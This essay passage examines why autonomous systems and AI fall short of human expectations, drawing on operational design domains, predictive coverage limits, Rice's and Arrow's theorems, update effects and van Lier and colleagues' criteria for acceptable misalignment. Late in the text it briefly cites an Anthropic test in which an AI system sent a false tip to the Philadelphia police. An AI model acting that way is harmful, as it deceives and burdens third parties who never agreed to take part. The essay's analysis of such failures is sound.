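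Marron and colleagues therefore recommend general rules for unfamiliar situations, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". They also suggest that a factory robot could nudge an unknown object to check whether it is just an empty box. Such rules will help in many situations that nobody listed, but they have exceptions too. Waymo's cars waited for help at dark junctions as a precaution, and some got in the way of emergency crews.

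A stronger reply is to restrict the operational design domain and test the system thoroughly within it. If a fenced site rules out 20 of the 30 conditions in the example, only 1,024 combinations remain, and engineers can test them all in less than 20 minutes. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and acknowledge that these restrictions reduce what the system can do.

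The reply works best where the owner controls the surroundings, as in a warehouse. On public roads, the car also has to detect when it has left its domain, which can be as hard as driving. Waymo's cars were supposed to stay out of closed freeway lanes, but sometimes failed to detect the closures.

### Calibration in every situation

Someone who doesn't know a system's rules can still learn from its record. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied what such a record can guarantee. In their example, a doctor uses each patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If patients under 25 make up 4% of the total, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they are right for about 99% of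 the others.

Statisticians call the overall guarantee marginal coverage, and it is easy to achieve. Suppose a taxi company has a program that predicts journey times, and tests it on 99 trips not used to build it. The company ranks the 99 errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is six minutes. If the program then predicts 20 minutes for the next trip, the company tells the passenger that it will take 20 minutes, give or take six.

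If the next trip comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. So there is at least a 95% chance that the error will be among the 95 smallest, and therefore no more than six minutes. This holds even if the program is poor, although the range will then be wider.

A passenger would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance of being right for a trip exactly like hers. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every input without assumptions about the data. A finite record almost certainly contains no trip exactly like hers, and nothing in it rules out that such trips are completely different from the recorded ones. Any method with this guarantee would therefore have to give ranges of infinite average length for situations that never exactly recur, which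 in effect means that her trip could take any amount of time.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to get it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%. But the ranges would be much wider. The researchers proved that, without assumptions, no method can do substantially better than this, because the requirement covers every possible group, including one made up largely of the method's own mistakes.

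A pilot or driver who learns only from experience may happen to have accurate expectations in every situation, but experience alone can't guarantee it. Assumptions can help. If a car brakes about as well at 41 miles per hour as at 40, tests at one speed help predict braking at the other, and with enough data the coverage in each situation can approach the target. Language models are a harder case because in *Humanity's First Exam* they often answered three versions of a question correctly and failed on the fourth.

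The most practical reply is to name the important groups in advance. The taxi company can rank its errors separately for day and night trips to guarantee 95% coverage for each. It needs at least 19 test trips in each group, because with fewer the method gives an infinite range. Ten yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024 groups, which would need at least 19,456 trips, and far more if some conditions were rare. Barber and colleagues show that groups can also overlap, as long as the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists later attempts to find guarantees between the two extremes.

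Reporting a system's accuracy separately for different groups of cases gives more detail, but only about distinctions somebody thought to make. Before the war in Iraq, a table of Patriot's accuracy might have had separate rows for missiles and aircraft, but probably not one for friendly jets descending with a broken identification system.

### Checking a program before it runs

People would not need to rely on a system's record if they could work out from its program what it will do. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property.

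The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can always tell whether another program will finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send the command to unlock a car's doors. To find out whether some program P will finish, an engineer could write a new program that runs P with its commands blocked, then unlocks the doors. The new program would unlock the doors only if P finished, so the engineer could use the checker to do what Turing proved impossible.

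But Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a program will finish. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and did the opposite, running forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish and stopping if it didn't. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so neither the procedure nor the door checker can exist.

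Rice's theorem still allows a lot of checking. Engineers can prove things about particular programs, and a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states, which someone could in principle check one by one. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so in practice the main obstacle is usually a program's size, not the theorem.

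Engineers can also choose programs that are easy to check. Suppose a huge neural network chooses a delivery robot's speed, but a ten-line program passes the network's request to the motor and lowers any speed above 10 miles per hour to 10. Without understanding the network, an engineer can prove that the robot will never command a higher speed. Replit's separation of development databases from live ones works similarly. Burton and colleagues describe car makers who confine machine learning to narrow functions and use parallel sensors to check the results, which makes the cars more expensive.

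These limits make a system more predictable by making it less adaptable. The robot, for example, can't speed up to avoid a reversing truck. Such limits also work only for properties that someone can state precisely. The rule "never command more than 10 miles per hour" is easy to check, unlike "never alarm a pedestrian." Even a correct program can produce a bad result if its inputs are wrong, as with the false sensor readings on the 737 MAX.

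### When people want different things

Better specifications and proofs can't satisfy two people who want incompatible things. Even deciding what a group wants overall can be difficult. Suppose a robotaxi can pick up its passenger in the bicycle lane, in the traffic lane or on a side street. The passenger wants the shortest walk. A cyclist wants the bicycle lane clear and would rather keep cars off the quiet side street. The driver behind the taxi wants it out of the way.

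| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Bicycle lane | Traffic lane | Side street |
| Cyclist | Traffic lane | Side street | Bicycle lane |
| Driver behind | Side street | Bicycle lane | Traffic lane |

By two votes to one, the group prefers the bicycle lane to the traffic lane, the traffic lane to the side street, and the side street to the bicycle lane. Wherever the taxi stops, two of the three people would agree on a place they prefer. If they vote on two options first and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides where the taxi stops.

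The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent group ranking. A reasonable rule should meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences should always decide the result. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can meet all three conditions.

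Some groups can still reach a clear decision, because Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Suppose three people want a car to wait zero, one and three seconds after a pedestrian has passed its bumper, and each prefers times closer to their own ideal. One second beats any other time in a majority vote. The rules in Arrow's theorem also don't take into account how strongly people feel. A planner who could measure everyone's inconvenience on a common scale could choose the option with the lowest total, but would have to decide how many minutes of a passenger's time equal one dangerous swerve by a cyclist.

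Even when a vote produces a clear winner, two of the three people in the last example don't get the wait they want. Conflicting wishes are therefore enough to leave a normative mismatch, as they were when Waymo's cars became more assertive. Arrow's theorem implies that designers also can't avoid the conflict by finding a perfectly neutral way to work out what "the public" wants.

But people can accept a decision they dislike if they think it was made fairly. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low may still think that cars ought to obey it, because an elected council had the right to set it. Similarly, the cyclist might come to think that the taxi ought to follow the city's rule on stopping, even though she voted against it. The taxi would then meet her normative expectation, though her preference would not have changed.

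This reply depends on people accepting the procedure. A cyclist who loses every vote has less reason to accept it than one who sometimes wins, and somebody has to decide who gets a vote. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) identify this as a basic difficulty in giving machines human values, because not everyone can take part in choosing those values. They add that a short list of values leaves much to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues found both problems in OpenAI's rules.

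### Expectations that keep changing

A system that matches everyone's expectations today might not match them next year, because success can make people more demanding. If users each year tolerate only half as many failures as they experienced the year before, a developer who halves the failures every year will never do better than they expect.

People also use improvements to ask more of a system. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that leaders respond to better technology by making systems do more, faster and in more complicated ways, which brings new kinds of failure. He adds that tuning a system for the events its designers planned for can make it more fragile when other events occur. Average performance then improves, but a larger share of the remaining failures are serious. For example, a robotaxi company that adds freeway service can offer faster trips, but its cars are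 then exposed to roadworks at high speed. The pattern Woods describes is common but not inevitable, because a developer could use an improvement only to make the existing service more reliable.

Updates cause a different problem, because they make what people have learned out of date. Suppose an assistant's monthly update changes what it does in 4% of situations, and over the following month its user corrects half of her outdated predictions. Her outdated predictions settle into a cycle, rising to 8% of situations after each update and falling to 4% before the next. If the developer stopped updating the assistant, they would soon almost disappear.

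One could reply that developers should change behaviour gradually. The table compares the monthly updates with larger quarterly ones that make the same total number of changes.

| | Every month | Every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Situations changed by each update | 4% | 12% |
| Outdated predictions just after an update | 8% | 13.7% |
| Outdated predictions just before the next | 4% | 1.7% |
| Average at the start of a month | 8% | 8% |

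Smaller updates avoid the worst moments but leave the average unchanged, and the user never gets the quiet period before a large update. Gradual change is therefore most useful when many simultaneous surprises would be dangerous. Explaining changes in advance could reduce the average as well. If the user learned half the changes this way, all her percentages would halve.

If a company introduces a change gradually by updating some cars before others, engineers can catch faults before they reach every car, but the mixed fleet can be harder to predict than either version alone. In the earlier example of a pedestrian crossing, cautious cars moved early 5% of the time and assertive ones 80%, so a resident who knew the style was right 95% or 80% of the time. If the company updates half its cars first and they all look alike, a car will move early 42.5% of the time on average. The resident's best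 guess is that it will wait, which is right only 57.5% of the time.

A company can explain an update to its customers, but it can't easily tell everyone who might cross the road. It also shouldn't always delay an update to give people time to adjust. Once Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses, parents would hardly have wanted it to correct this gradually.

### When is a mismatch acceptable?

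Van Lier and colleagues argue that robots that keep learning new skills after they leave the factory cannot be fully aligned with human values, in theory or in practice. Engineers could try to build robots with moral understanding of their own, but nobody knows how, and the robots might not share our values. Engineers could instead give robots a set of values, but people disagree about values and change them, and engineers may be unable to capture all the exceptions. Since some mismatch will remain, people need a way to decide how much of it to accept, and van Lier and colleagues propose one for these robots.

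These difficulties show convincingly that nobody can guarantee full alignment. They are less convincing as proof that full alignment is impossible, because most of them are things that might go wrong. The proposal doesn't depend on such a proof, however. Van Lier and colleagues also point out that even a very closely aligned robot might learn to do something unacceptable, so making alignment as close as possible isn't enough.

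They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designers do, so the designers keep the heights low and the ground soft. Similarly, the remaining risk from a robot is acceptable if it is limited, if there is a good justification for imposing it, and if people can revise their assessment of it. These criteria would fill a gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable but does not fully define what that means.

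To judge whether harm is limited, Van Lier and colleagues would consider how likely and how severe it is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can undo the damage. They also ask whether many small risks could add up to a large one. This approach works well when engineers can firmly limit the harm. Replit's barrier around the live database is an example, because engineers can check that it exists.

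The criterion is harder to apply when harm is unlikely but severe. The paper states that a low probability does not make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Death is irreversible and every car could kill someone, so a literal reading would rule out all cars, including those with human drivers. If the point is only that a low probability isn't enough, somebody still has to decide what else is needed. The criterion also doesn't settle whether a robot that causes 1,000 bruises a year is better or worse than one that causes a death every ten years.

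A small risk can still be unfair. To judge whether a risk is justified, the researchers ask who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and whether those people can get protection or compensation. Whether people put up with the technology is a separate question, since they may lack information or have no alternative. Anthropic's test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police clearly fails this standard because the police had not agreed to take part, even though the harm was small.

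Waymo's school-bus violations are a less clear case. Children bore the risk and had no say, while passengers and other road users may have benefited from fewer crashes. The criterion directs attention to the children, but reasonable people applying it could still disagree about whether the benefits to others justified the risk. They would need a fair way to settle this, and the criterion does not include one.

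**Open to revision.** New risks can appear after a system is in use, as when hotter summers made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children. This criterion is the easiest to check. It requires someone to be collecting evidence, have the authority to stop the system and be able to act in time. California's DMV had the authority to stop Waymo's freeway driving and used it. Nobody could reassess the risk from Anthropic's test until the company noticed the tip. Revising an assessment also protects only people the system has not yet harmed, so it is a poor substitute for a firm limit on a weapon.

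To meet these criteria, van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages. Developers would first test what a robot can do and make its appearance match. They would remove eyes that can't see, for example, because people would assume they work. Experts would then decide where the robot is suitable. It would learn to be useful in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, under supervision, before anyone could take it home. At home it could learn only behaviours within limits set during the earlier stages.

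The researchers compare living with robots to living with animals. A dog doesn't share its owner's values, but people know roughly what dogs can and can't do, and can act accordingly. The comparison supports the researchers' idea that people can predict the range of a robot's behaviour without predicting each action. But people have had thousands of years to learn about dogs, and a dog doesn't acquire new abilities overnight. A robot that learns continually would need enforceable limits to be as easy to live with, and tight limits would prevent some useful learning.

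Nobody appears to have tried the whole process yet. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would supervise the stages, and whether the approach would suit systems without a robot body, such as those based on language models. Keeping an assessment open to revision can also make a robot less predictable. If experts change what a robot may do whenever they discover a new risk, the people who live with it will have to keep learning what to expect.
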